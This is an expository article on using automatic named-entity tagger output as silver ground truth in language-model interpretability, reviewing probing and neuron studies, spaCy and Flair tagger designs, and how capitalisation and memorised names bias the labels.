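# Using the output of automatic named-entity taggers as ground truth in language model interpretability

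## What silver entity labels are and why interpretability studies use them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each token, the model computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to find out what these represent. Some look for parts of a model that respond to the names of people, places and organisations, which requires knowing which tokens are names. Human annotators can label the names, but many researchers use a named-entity tagger, a program that labels them automatically, and treat its output as correct.

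*Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003), which reports on a competition between taggers, gives "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad" as an example of labelled text. The first row of labels below comes from that paper. The second is invented, and shows how a tagger might label the sentence if the surname was rare in its training data.

| | U.N. | official | Ekeus | heads | for | Baghdad | . |
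|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | organisation | – | person | – | – | location | – |
| By a tagger | organisation | – | – | – | – | location | – |

Each marked stretch of text is a named entity. Gold labels are those that human annotators make or check under written guidelines. Silver labels come from a tagger, and a researcher then uses them as if they were correct. The meaning of "silver" varies a little between papers. *WikiNEuRal* (Tedeschi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2021) uses it for training data built automatically from Wikipedia. In *IntLawNER* (2026), a dataset of references to treaties, court cases and other legal sources, the silver labels come from a large language model, and the gold labels are the labels as they stood after an audit. The two sets are almost the same size, with 8,100 silver spans and 8,094 gold. But court instruments fell from 282 to 83 and case citations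 rose from 494 to 622, so similar totals are poor evidence that the labels match.

What counts as an entity depends on the annotation guidelines. The CoNLL-2003 corpus labels persons, organisations, locations and a miscellaneous type that includes adjectives such as "Italian" and events such as "1000 Lakes Rally". spaCy, a popular open-source text-processing library, describes a named entity as a real-world object with a name, but its default taggers also mark numeric expressions, so "$1 billion" is an entity under spaCy's scheme but not under CoNLL-2003's.

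A tagger's precision against gold labels is the share of its marks that are correct, and its recall is the share of the true entities that it marks. In the table, the tagger marks two of the three entities and nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.8 here. If the tagger had found all three names but also marked "official", its precision would be 3/4, its recall 1 and its F1 about 0.86.

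Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder count an entity as correct only if the tagger marks exactly the right stretch of text. A tagger that marks "Francisco" but leaves out "San" gets no credit, although it has labelled one of the two tokens correctly. Interpretability studies usually have an activation for every token, so they tend to compare token by token. A tagger's published F1 normally follows the exact-match rule, so it doesn't quite measure the token-level errors that matter in these studies.

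### Neurons, features and probes

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron as the output of a single dimension of any component of a network. In the base version of BERT, an early language model, the output of one layer has 768 neurons and that of one attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) has 64. A neuron produces one number for each word in a corpus. In early studies, researchers worked out what a neuron did by reading the passages on which it was most active and looking for what they had in common. This method does not scale to a whole network, and it works badly for neurons that play different roles in different contexts. If the words are labeled, a program can instead rank every neuron by how closely its activity follows a given set of labels, such as those for names.

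Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the roles that a single neuron mixes together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the language model's activations. In its basic form, it turns a vector of activations x into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, f = ReLU(Wx + b), then approximates x as a sum of learned directions weighted by the entries of f. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of f, which leaves most entries at zero for any given token. Each entry of f is a feature, but the training doesn't identify what it stands for. There may be tens of thousands of features, so reading example passages for every one is slow, and labels are again a shortcut. Neurons and features both have one activation per token, and "unit" here means either.

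A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's activations. In the simplest case, it computes a weighted sum of the activations at a token, w·x + b, and converts the result into a probability that the token belongs to an entity. The researcher fits the weights on one part of the text and measures accuracy or F1 on another. The size of each weight then serves as a rough measure of how much the corresponding neuron contributes, though the ranking of neurons depends on how the researcher penalises large weights. Sajjad and colleagues explain that an L1 penalty picks out a few specialised neurons, while an L2 penalty spreads the weight over groups of neurons. They also warn that a probe may memorise its task even if the model hasn't learned the concept, and that the method works only for concepts with annotated data. The researcher uses the labels both to train the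 probe and to evaluate it.

### Hypothesis functions and affinity measures

*DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a general system for running these comparisons and sets out their common form. A record d is a sequence of symbols, such as characters or words. A unit u has a behaviour u(d), one number per symbol. To test a guess about what the unit detects, the researcher writes a hypothesis function h(d), which also returns one number per symbol. In the paper's example, a model completes database queries, and the hypothesis that some unit detects the keyword SELECT becomes a function that returns 1 for each of the six characters of SELECT and 0 for everything else in the query. The values need not be binary, since a hypothesis about counting could return a running count. The function can be as complicated as the researcher likes, provided its output is the same length as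 the unit's.

For entities, the usual hypothesis function returns 1 for a token that is part of a name and 0 for any other token. Taggers often also record where a name begins, but this function ignores that. For the sentence about Ekeus, it returns 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 from the gold labels and 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 from the tagger's labels.

An affinity measure then compares h(d) with the behaviour of the units. Some measures take one unit at a time. DeepBase offers, among others:

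- Pearson's correlation between the two lists of numbers
- mutual information
- the difference between the unit's mean activation where h is 1 and where h is 0
- the Jaccard coefficient, which is the overlap between the symbols on which the unit is active and those on which h is 1, divided by all the symbols in either set

Other measures evaluate a group of units together. With logistic regression, the linear probe described above, the group's score is the F1 of the predictions and each unit's score is its coefficient.

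Suppose a unit's activations on the seven tokens are 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.7 and 0. Under the gold labels, the mean is 0.8 on the three name tokens and 0.025 on the other four, so the difference of means is 0.775. The tagger doesn't label "Ekeus" as a name, so under its labels the means are 0.8 and 0.18, and the difference drops to 0.62 even though the activations haven't changed.

This scheme does not require h to be correct. Sellam and colleagues treat both human annotations and the output of a program as functions that return values. In their own study of an English-to-German translation model, they used a part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, directly as a hypothesis. The tagger came from CoreNLP, Stanford's language-processing toolkit. They say that devising suitable hypothesis functions is still an open area of research. They also note that testing many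 units against many hypotheses will produce some high scores by chance, so DeepBase includes a check that swaps words in the input, although this check still uses h to determine which swaps should matter.

### Why researchers use taggers

Gold labels are scarce because they are expensive. The English part of the CoNLL-2003 corpus has about 301,000 tokens in 1,393 articles, and the organisers also supplied 17 million tokens of English without entity labels. A few hundred thousand tokens may be enough to fit a probe for names in general, but they can be far too few for studying sparse autoencoder features, because many features fire rarely. A feature that is active on one token in every 100,000 would fire about three times in the whole English corpus. A tagger can label as much text as the researcher has time to run through it.

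The corpora also cover a narrow range of writing. All of the English text in CoNLL-2003 is Reuters news, with the training and development sets drawn from ten days at the end of August 1996 and the test set from that December. The German text comes from one newspaper in one week of 1992. Tedeschi and colleagues describe the same pattern more widely. In their account, hand-labelled entity datasets exist for few languages, are often small, and tend to stay within one genre such as news. They cite a result of Nothman and colleagues from 2013 that bears on how much this matters. On hand-labelled Wikipedia sentences, taggers that had learned from gold newswire did poorly next to taggers that had learned from automatically labelled Wikipedia text. If names look different enough in the two genres to throw off a tagger, a unit's score on old newswire may be a bad guide to what it does on web pages,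 fiction or chat. (The same result is a reason to worry about running a newswire tagger on such text.)

Access can be awkward too. The CoNLL-2003 organisers put their label files online without the words, which come from the Reuters Corpus, so researchers must get the text separately before they can run a model on the sentences.

Often, though, a study uses silver labels mainly because it has already chosen its texts for other reasons. *Dive into the Chasm* (2024) tests how well probes carry over from one topic to another, so it needed datasets with a topic label on each text. The datasets it used had no linguistic labels, so it used spaCy's small English model to label parts of speech, grammatical structure and named entities. The paper gives an F1 of 85.0 for that model on entities and treats the labels as reliable. But F1 can't be calculated without gold labels, so the figure must come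 from other texts, and the tagger's accuracy on the study's own texts is unknown.

Interpretability studies also use automatic labels because they are convenient and scale to large amounts of text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses several hundred automated tests to sort neurons into families. Some tests check a token's spelling, such as whether it is all capitals or contains a digit, and others use grammatical labels from spaCy. Each test assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token the model reads, which no annotator could do by hand for hundreds of tests.

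I think there is a good, though limited, case for using silver labels, because many questions would go unstudied without them.

### Capital letters on both sides of the comparison

Silver labels cause difficulty for one question in particular, whether a unit tracks entities or only capital letters, because the program that produces the labels uses capital letters itself. A capital letter is a surface cue, a property of a word's form that one can recognise without understanding the sentence. Another surface cue is the word's presence in a gazetteer, a list of known names. Eleven of the sixteen systems in the 2003 competition used such lists, and a neural tagger may instead have memorised names in its weights.

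Even with gold labels, the sentence about Ekeus cannot distinguish detecting names from detecting capital letters. A function that returns 1 for every token with a capital letter gives 1 0 1 0 0 1 0, which matches the gold labels exactly. To tell these apart, a researcher needs text in which some names are not capitalized or some capitalized words are not names, and the quality of the labels matters most in such text.

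spaCy's *Linguistic Features*, a page of the library's documentation, happens to contain such a case. The text is "fb is hiring a new vice president of global policy", and spaCy's small English model fails to mark "fb", short for Facebook, as an entity. Now compare two imaginary units, one that fires on capital letters and one that fires on names however people write them. The capital-letter unit stays silent throughout and agrees with the tagger on all ten tokens. The name unit fires on "fb", and the silver labels count that as a mistake. Gold labels would rank the two units the other way round.

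The tagger and the capital-letter unit both miss "fb", which makes it a shared error. The tagger also misses "Ekeus", but both imaginary units fire on that token and are penalized equally for it. An overall F1 score does not distinguish these two kinds of miss. The "fb" example also does not prove that the lowercase letters caused the failure, since the tagger might have missed the abbreviation in capitals too.

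## What published studies did with tagger labels

*Dive into the Chasm* took entity labels directly from spaCy and trained probes to predict them. Several other studies used spaCy or a similar program to get part-of-speech and other grammatical labels. Some of their results, such as attention heads that focus on proper nouns, are easy to mistake for results about entities.

### Probing for entity types

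The main dataset in *Dive into the Chasm* is UKP ArgMin, which contains 25,492 arguments about eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy. spaCy found 25,892 entities of 17 types in them. For each example, the researchers ran the whole sentence through a language model, averaged the activations over the entity's tokens, and trained a linear probe to predict the entity's type from this average. The probe only has to classify entities that have already been found, for example by deciding whether "Colorado" is a place, a person or an organisation.

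The researchers compared seven language models of 12 to 121 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2. They also included GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They tested each probe on examples from the topics it had trained on, then retrained it without the test topics and tested it again. They scored the probes by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each type, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

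Across the eight models, average F1 for entities fell 4.5 points, from 46.3 on familiar topics to 41.8 on new ones. The drops for parts of speech (0.5) and grammatical relations (1.2) were much smaller. The researchers conclude that models generalise less well on tasks that depend on meaning, but the results by type suggest a different explanation. The table gives F1 for two models, ALBERT and DeBERTa.

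| Type | ALBERT, familiar topics | ALBERT, new topics | DeBERTa, familiar topics | DeBERTa, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 82.7 | 81.7 | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| Organisation | 80.2 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 79.8 |
| Country, city or state | 89.4 | 88.6 | 90.0 | 88.6 |
| Nationality, religious or political group | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Date | 95.3 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Ordinal number | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
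| Percentage | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Other number | 95.0 | 91.2 | 95.3 | 88.3 |
| Sum of money | 95.0 | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| Reported average | 48.6 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 42.4 |

All the scores for familiar topics are above 80, but the reported averages are below 50. The paper lists scores for only nine of the 17 types. ALBERT's nine scores on familiar topics add up to 825.9, and dividing by 17 gives 48.6, the reported average. The same calculation reproduces the other three averages in the table, so the probe must have scored zero, or very close to it, on the other eight types.

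It also shows that most of the drop comes from sums of money. DeBERTa's F1 for that type falls from 96.5 to 0, which lowers its average over 17 types by 5.7 points, out of a total drop of 6.4. For ALBERT, money accounts for 2.3 of 2.8 points. Persons, organisations and places together account for less than 0.3 points in either model. The researchers mention that over half of the money examples come from a single topic, but they treat the overall gap as a finding about meaning.

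The numeric types in spaCy's scheme cause this problem even if all of spaCy's labels are correct. A study with the four CoNLL-2003 types would have had no money category, and these models would probably have shown a drop of one or two points for names. The results on the paper's second dataset fit this explanation. On 51,284 tweets about five financial topics, the average drop was 0.9 points for entities and 0.7 for parts of speech, so the large gap for entities did not reappear.

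The rare types also affect the results for larger models. A model with a perfect score on the nine listed types and zero on the rare ones would average only 52.9. Pythia, a model with 12 billion parameters, reached 57.3 on familiar topics, and a version trained on data without duplicates reached 64.5, so both must have got some of the rare types right. Larger models may really be better at rare types, but the paper gives only a single overall accuracy for spaCy's entity labels, so it's unclear how accurate the labels for rare types are.

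GloVe cannot use context, so its results show how much of this task a probe can solve from the words alone. It scored 43.4 on familiar topics, about five points below the best of the small models, but only 26.5 on parts of speech, where the best score was 80.2. It seems someone who knows the words in a name can usually guess its type. Entities missing from the probes' training data made up about a third of the test examples on familiar topics, and probes did worse on them. For five of the models, F1 on these entities averaged 6.0 points below the overall figure.

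Capital letters probably matter less here. The study used the uncased version of BERT, which converts all text to lower case, and it still scored 45.4. Capitals help a reader notice a name but do little to show whether it belongs to a person or a company. Familiar names are the more worrying surface cue for a probe that only assigns types.

### How the researchers defended the labels

The researchers defend spaCy's labels in an appendix. They point out that the published F1 of 85.0 covers both finding entities and assigning their types, whereas their probes only assign types. That is fair, because an entity that spaCy misses never becomes an example and so cannot have a wrong label. But the misses still affect which entities end up in the sample. If spaCy tends to miss unfamiliar names, the probe's training and test data will contain too many easy names. spaCy can also mark a phrase that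 isn't an entity, which then enters the data with a type. The appendix doesn't report how often spaCy picks the right type once it has found an entity, and the argument is incomplete without that figure.

They also argue that the labels are reliable because the tasks have the same order of difficulty as in earlier work, with grammatical relations hardest, then entity types, then parts of speech. The order holds for all seven language models, in both F1 and accuracy. It does not hold for GloVe, which has accuracies of 39.5 for grammatical relations, 46.6 for parts of speech and 78.8 for entity types on familiar topics.

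However, the order of three tasks is a very weak test of label quality. There are only six possible orders, so a random one would match one time in six. BERT's accuracies on familiar topics were 76.1, 85.2 and 89.2, so its accuracy on entity types could have been up to nine points lower, or almost four points higher, without changing the order. And if spaCy consistently makes the same mistake, such as labelling a certain kind of company as a person, a probe can learn the mistake and be scored as correct.

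Their other argument is that accuracy gets closer to earlier results as they add data. With 320,000 examples instead of 40,000, BERT's accuracy on familiar topics rose from 76.1 to 86.3 for grammatical relations and from 89.2 to 93.7 for parts of speech. The entries for entities are blank, probably because spaCy had found only 25,892 entities in the whole dataset and there were no more to add. This evidence therefore supports only the grammatical labels.

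The researchers also ran the same probes on language models with random weights, and F1 for entities on familiar topics fell to between 5.0 and 16.3. (The headings for entities and parts of speech seem to be swapped in these tables, since the differences only add up the other way round.) The drop shows that the probes depend on something the models learned in training, but it doesn't show that the labels are right, because a trained model would also predict spaCy's mistakes better than a random one.

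The other check used tweets, where F1 for entities on familiar topics was between 21.7 and 32.4, compared with 41.5 to 48.8 on the arguments. The researchers attributed the lower scores to the more specialised domain. They may be right, but spaCy labelled the tweets too, and it might also do worse on them. Without gold labels for some of the tweets, we can't tell whether the scores are lower because the model represents the entities badly or because spaCy labels them badly.

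The paper's example of an entity label looks wrong. The sentence is "I think there is a lot we can learn from Colorado and Washington State", and the label is "PERS", for person, although both names in it are places. This could be a slip in preparing the table, since spaCy's code for a person is "PERSON". The researchers published their labels along with the code, so readers can check a sample by hand to estimate how common such errors are.

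I find the fine-tuning experiment more convincing than the comparisons with earlier work. The researchers fine-tuned five of the models to judge whether an argument was for or against its topic, then repeated the probing. On familiar topics, F1 for entities fell by 29.7 points for RoBERTa and 25.0 for ALBERT, but rose by 1.0 for BERT. The labels were the same before and after, so their errors alone can't explain such large changes. It is less certain exactly what RoBERTa lost, since the probe measures how well RoBERTa's activations predict spaCy's types, whether or not those types are correct.

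### Studies with other automatic labels

Four other studies compare parts of a model with automatic labels, and nearly all of those labels describe grammar. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) looks for neurons that track properties such as tense. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) measures which parts of speech the attention heads focus on. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* bases its neuron families partly on spaCy's grammatical labels. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) groups words by their activations and checks whether the groups match existing categories.

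| Study | Model | Text | Automatic labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | Recurrent translation models | United Nations documents | spaCy: tense, noun phrases | F1 or accuracy of a classifier that sees one neuron |
| Vig and Belinkov | GPT-2 small | 10,000 Wikipedia sentences | spaCy: parts of speech, grammatical relations | Share of a head's attention |
| *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* | GPT-2 models from five random seeds | 100 million tokens of the Pile, a large mixed collection | spaCy: parts of speech, grammatical roles, word forms | Reduction in variance |
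| Dalvi and colleagues | BERT base, cased | About 210,000 tokens of 2018 news | Classifiers built on BERT: parts of speech, semantic tags and others | Whether 90% of a group has the same label |

### Neurons chosen without labels

Bau and colleagues wanted to find important neurons without annotation. They trained 18 models, three for each of five target languages and three that copied English. They reasoned that if a neuron matters, similar neurons should appear in other models. One method scored each neuron by its strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any neuron in any other model. To test the rankings, they set neurons to zero in an English–Spanish model. With most of their methods, removing the top 10% lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points. Removing the bottom 10% lowered it by only 2 or 3.

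One study first identified neurons, then used spaCy to find out what they did. For tense, it fitted a simple statistical model that predicts spaCy's label from a single neuron's activation. A top-scoring neuron in an English–Arabic model reached an F1 of 0.56. Its activation was positive on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published". It was also negative on "held", which has no "-ed" ending, so the neuron must use more than the word's ending.

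But the neuron was also weakly positive on "videos" and "punishments", plural nouns that end in "s" as many present-tense verbs do. The researchers noticed this by looking at the activations word by word. If spaCy had mistaken "punishments" for a verb, the neuron's F1 would have gone up. Reading the activations also showed that a neuron that seemed to detect years responded to "7439th" and "10.15" too, apparently because they contain four digits. Scoring that neuron against date labels might have hidden this.

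The results for noun phrases are harder to interpret. The task was to say whether a word begins a noun phrase, continues one or falls outside, and the best neuron in each of the 15 translation models had an accuracy between 0.64 and 0.79. The table doesn't include the frequency of the most common answer, so it's unclear how much better this is than always guessing that answer.

Bau and colleagues then changed the activations to see whether the translations would change. Altering the single most predictive neuron in an English–Spanish model turned past tense into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. They had less success with grammatical number (37%) and gender (21%), even when they altered five neurons. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the neuron affects what the model does. But spaCy labelled the tense of the translations too, so the success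 rates depend on its accuracy on Spanish text, some of which the intervention had damaged.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, the researchers also started by comparing models. They looked for neurons that correlate strongly with a neuron in each of four other models trained from different random seeds, after subtracting a baseline for chance similarity. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed their threshold. They then compared the activations v of these neurons with the labels y from their automated tests, using the reduction in variance:

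1 − [(1 − β) · var(v | y = 0) + β · var(v | y = 1)] / var(v)

Here β is the share of tokens with the label 1. The score is 1 if the activation is constant within each group of tokens but differs between the groups, and 0 if the groups have the same mean. It equals the square of Pearson's correlation between v and y. For the invented unit and the sentence about Ekeus, the score is 0.97 with the gold labels. It falls to 0.52 with the tagger's labels because the tagger missed one name, which puts a large activation in the wrong group.

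The researchers used spaCy's labels to find neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms throughout the network. SpaCy's grammatical labels did not help them find neurons that respond to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, so for these they used labels for the source of each text and topics they had named by hand. They say this approach left many interpretable neurons undiscovered.

spaCy's entity labels might have helped a little, but they are too coarse for neurons like these. A place label covers Toronto and Osaka alike. A neuron that responded perfectly to Canadian places would have high precision against that label and very low recall, so its overall score could be poor. The researcher would need a list of Canadian places, or a tool that links each name to a particular place.

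The timing of a neuron's response can cause a similar problem. After the researchers found a neuron that responds when the previous token contains a comma, they reran some of their tests with every label shifted one token later. They found many more neurons that respond to the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6. Similarly, a neuron that fires just after a name would score poorly against ordinary entity labels, even if it fired after every name and nowhere else.

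Both teams chose their neurons by comparing models, so spaCy's errors did not affect which neurons they considered important. Those errors could only lead the researchers to misdescribe a neuron or miss what it does. In studies that search a whole network for the best match with a tagger's labels, the tagger's errors also affect which units are selected, because the search favours units that make the same errors.

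### Attention heads and proper nouns

Vig and Belinkov come closest to measuring attention to names. When GPT-2 processes a token, each attention head distributes its attention over that token and the earlier ones, with weights that add up to 1. They calculated the share of each head's total attention that went to tokens with a given part-of-speech tag. They left out attention to the first token of a sentence, which took up 57% of the total on average and seemed to be where attention went by default when no other token was relevant.

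For example, a token might give 0.5 of its attention to the first token in the sentence, 0.3 to "Ekeus", 0.1 to "Baghdad" and 0.1 to ordinary words. Proper nouns then receive 0.4 of the 0.5 that doesn't go to the first token, a share of 80%. If spaCy tagged "Ekeus" as a common noun, the share would drop to 20%. One tagging error can change this share a lot when a head concentrates on few tokens, although such errors would partly average out over 10,000 sentences.

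GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and many of them attend disproportionately to a particular part of speech. One head gives 43% of its attention to common nouns, compared with an average of 21% over all heads. For 13 of the 16 part-of-speech tags, at least one head gives more than double the average share. The five heads that focus most on proper nouns are all in the last three layers, while the top five for determiners such as "the" are in the first four. The researchers suggest that the proper-noun heads may be in the deeper layers because several heads there focus on named entities, which may require more context.

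This is plausible, but the researchers measured proper nouns, which overlap heavily with named entities but are not the same. For example, the "of" in "Bank of England" is part of an entity but is not a proper noun, and "Monday" is a proper noun but not an entity in CoNLL-2003. The researchers could have used spaCy's entity labels in the same formula, but they didn't.

To gather evidence about entities, they ranked sentences for each head by the largest attention weight between any two tokens, and read those at the top. One head in the last layer attends from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Amman, Jordan", which presumably helps the model predict the country or state that comes next. They report other heads that detect people, places and dates, and add that most heads capture several kinds of pattern.

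Reading the top sentences avoids tagger errors, but they show only where a head's attention is strongest. They don't show how many place names the head doesn't attend to, or how often it attends as strongly to something else. The researcher could have estimated both with entity labels. For the head that attends back from commas, the researcher would also need to count only attention from commas, since its attention from other tokens may follow a different pattern.

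### Clusters of words in BERT

Dalvi and colleagues began by running news sentences through BERT and sorting the words at each layer into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their activations. Before clustering, they cut about 5 million tokens to 210,000 to save memory, dropping function words, words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. As a result, the names that appear most often in the news are missing from the clusters.

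The researchers then compared the clusters with existing categories. They counted a cluster as a match if at least 90% of its tokens had the same label. In the final layer, 297 clusters matched a part of speech and 229 matched a pattern of capital letters. Another 96 matched a semantic tag, from a set that includes a tag for persons. When the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, about half of the clusters matched.

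The part-of-speech and semantic labels came from classifiers built on BERT, so the labels and the clusters both depend on the same kind of model. The casing labels need no tagger, because a program can read them directly from the word. A cluster of surnames in ordinary news text will match both "proper noun" and "starts with a capital", so the 297 and the 229 overlap, and neither number is a count of entity clusters.

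Human annotators examined 279 clusters from BERT's final layer, judged 243 to be meaningful, and used 174 different labels. Many clusters received both a label for names and one for capital letters. The clusters were also much narrower than the types in a typical tagger. BERT had separate clusters for soccer players, actors and places in Germany, whereas a tagger would label all the soccer players and actors "person".

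The researchers used these narrower labels in a small experiment on neurons. A probe needed 74 neurons to detect persons in the semantic tag dataset, but only 19 to detect Muslim names. They conclude that narrower labels can reveal more specialised neurons. But the probe for Muslim names had to separate 2,748 names from an equal number of randomly chosen examples of other kinds. If few of those examples were names, the probe could have done well by detecting names in general, or even capital letters. The labels were also silver labels, produced by a classifier that the researchers had trained on the hand-labelled clusters. The classifier had a precision of 75% on held-out clusters, and the researchers then kept only its most confident predictions.

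Clusters that match casing are rarest in BERT's lower layers and become more common towards the top. Dalvi and colleagues say this is because capital letters in English mark named entities, which the upper layers need to track. But edited news text has the same limitation as the sentence about Ekeus, and BERT may just be grouping words by their capitals.

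## Choosing a tagger: training data, cues and known errors

spaCy's own entity tagger takes capitalization as an input, so capital letters can directly affect its labels. Miranda, Kádár and colleagues (2022), in *Multi hash embeddings in spaCy*, explain that the default tagger describes each word by four features. NORM is the word in lower case, with some spelling variants merged. PREFIX is the first character and SUFFIX is the last three. SHAPE replaces capitals with X, lower-case letters with x and digits with d, and cuts runs of the same symbol to at most four.

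| Word | NORM | PREFIX | SUFFIX | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekeus | ekeus | E | eus | Xxxxx |
| ekeus | ekeus | e | eus | xxxx |
| Baghdad | baghdad | B | dad | Xxxxx |
| official | official | o | ial | xxxx |
| FB | fb | F | FB | XX |
| fb | fb | f | fb | xx |

Writing "ekeus" instead of "Ekeus" changes the word's PREFIX and SHAPE but not its NORM or SUFFIX. The tagger can therefore learn to recognize particular names from NORM and capital letters from PREFIX and SHAPE.

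### How spaCy and Flair find entities

spaCy keeps a table of a few thousand rows of learned numbers for each feature. Four hash functions, fixed rules that turn any string into a row number, each pick a row for the word. The feature's vector is the sum of those rows:

e(s) = E[h₁(s) mod n] + E[h₂(s) mod n] + E[h₃(s) mod n] + E[h₄(s) mod n]

Here s is the feature's value, E is the table and n is the number of rows in E. Two names may share one row, but they almost never share all four, so the tagger can hold separate vectors for many more names than the table has rows. A small network then combines the four features' vectors into one.

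spaCy's *Model Architectures*, a page of the library's documentation, recommends the same four features and describes the next steps. A convolutional network mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours. With d layers and a window of w words on each side, it covers 2dw + 1 words, so the recommended four layers and window of one give nine. Evidence five words away from a name can't reach that name's vector.

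The recogniser then moves through the sentence from left to right. At each token, it scores the possible actions: start an entity of some type, continue it, close it, mark the token as an entity by itself, or move on. For "San Francisco", it should start a place at "San" and close it at "Francisco". spaCy's *EntityRecognizer*, another documentation page, warns that this method assumes the most decisive information is close to an entity's first tokens. The method is a poor fit for long names recognisable only from a word in the middle, such as those of some laws and books. Entities also can't overlap, so the recogniser can't mark "England" separately inside "Bank of England".

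spaCy's most accurate English pipeline keeps the recogniser but replaces the word features and the convolutional network with RoBERTa, a transformer language model related to BERT. The model card, Explosion's *en_core_web_trf* (Explosion is the company behind spaCy), gives an entity precision of 90.08, a recall of 90.30 and an F1 of 90.19 for version 3.7.3. The small pipeline in *Dive into the Chasm* had an F1 of 85.0. Version 3.8.0, which DanKau's *en_core_web_trf-3.8.0-onnx* repackages, is newer, so a study should report which version it ran. This pipeline has no SHAPE feature, but RoBERTa's vocabulary distinguishes capitals from small letters, so the cue is still available.

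Flair, another open-source library, started from a different design. Its early taggers used two language models that read the text one character at a time, in opposite directions, and could pick up capitals and word endings without any hand-made features. A bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the sentence both ways, turned the resulting word vectors into a score for every label at every token. A conditional random field, or CRF, then chose the sequence of labels y with the highest total:

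S(y) = Σᵢ [P(i, yᵢ) + A(yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ)]

P(i, yᵢ) is the network's score for giving token i the label yᵢ, and A is a learned score for one label following another. For example, A can give a very low score to a place label followed by a label that continues a person's name. Many of the experiments below use this combination, the BiLSTM-CRF.

According to a third-party directory page, PromptLayer's *ner english ontonotes large*, Flair's large OntoNotes tagger is a fine-tuned version of XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual transformer, and takes text from the surrounding document as input along with the sentence. It labels each word using the vector of the word's first subword token, without an LSTM or a CRF. The page reports an F1 of 90.93, too close to spaCy's 90.19 to decide between the two taggers.

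Both taggers were trained on OntoNotes 5, a hand-labelled corpus that covers news, phone conversations and websites. Its English training set has about 1.09 million tokens, over five times as many as CoNLL-2003's. Both taggers also use the 18 OntoNotes entity types. *Malaysian English News Decoded* (Chanthran, Soon and colleagues, 2024) divides these into 11 kinds of name and seven kinds of value, such as dates and sums of money.

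### Lists of names and memorised names

Some older taggers kept their gazetteers as explicit lists, so a researcher can count how many tokens in a study's text appear on them. A neural tagger has no such list, but its word vectors can serve a similar purpose. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang et al., 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which vectors learned from Wikipedia and Reuters put "france" closest to Austria, Belgium, Germany and Italy. A tagger that has learned that France is a place can then label Belgium correctly even if Belgium never appears in its training data. The vectors in spaCy's *en_core_web_lg*, the large pipeline without a transformer, cover 514,157 words. By default, spaCy looks them up by exact spelling, so "baghdad" and "Baghdad" need separate entries.

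Agarwal, Yang and colleagues measured how much taggers depend on the words themselves by building versions that could use only the word or only its context. All were trained on CoNLL-2003. The table shows F1 for individual tokens, not for exact matches.

| Available information | CoNLL-2003 news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Each training word's most frequent label | 67.7 | 39.8 |
| Word vector only | 77.2 | 53.4 |
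| Context only, BiLSTM-CRF | 59.8 | 30.2 |
| Word and context, BiLSTM-CRF | 91.0 | 63.6 |
| Word only, BERT | 80.3 | 58.0 |
| Context only, BERT | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Word and context, BERT | 92.5 | 75.2 |

On news text, a BERT tagger given one word at a time scores within about 12 points of the full version. The researchers conclude that taggers score well mainly because they learn the names. The gap between words and context is smaller on MUC-6, another news dataset, where BERT scored 76.5 from words alone and 73.5 from context alone.

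Some of these errors also arise because a sentence often doesn't contain enough information to show whether a missing name is a company or a city. Human annotators saw sentences that the context-only BiLSTM-CRF had got wrong, with the name hidden, and they couldn't infer the type in most of them either. But some contexts do make the type clear, and the taggers still got some of those wrong.

Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, tested the role of memorised names more directly. They replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with the same name, repeated this with 20 names from each country, and averaged the results. The sentences were otherwise unchanged, so any change in the score must come from the names. The table gives recall for persons.

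| Names in the test set | BiLSTM-CRF, word vectors | BiLSTM-CRF, words and characters | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Common US names | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Difficult US names | 87.4 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Indonesian | 84.6 | 91.0 | 85.8 |
| Vietnamese | 78.2 | 78.5 | 84.2 |

The difficult US names include Native American and African American names, as well as names that are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown. Precision barely changed for BERT and stayed above 94 for the other two taggers, so the lower scores come almost entirely from missed names. When "Trinity Washington" filled every name slot, the word-vector tagger's F1 fell to 37.8.

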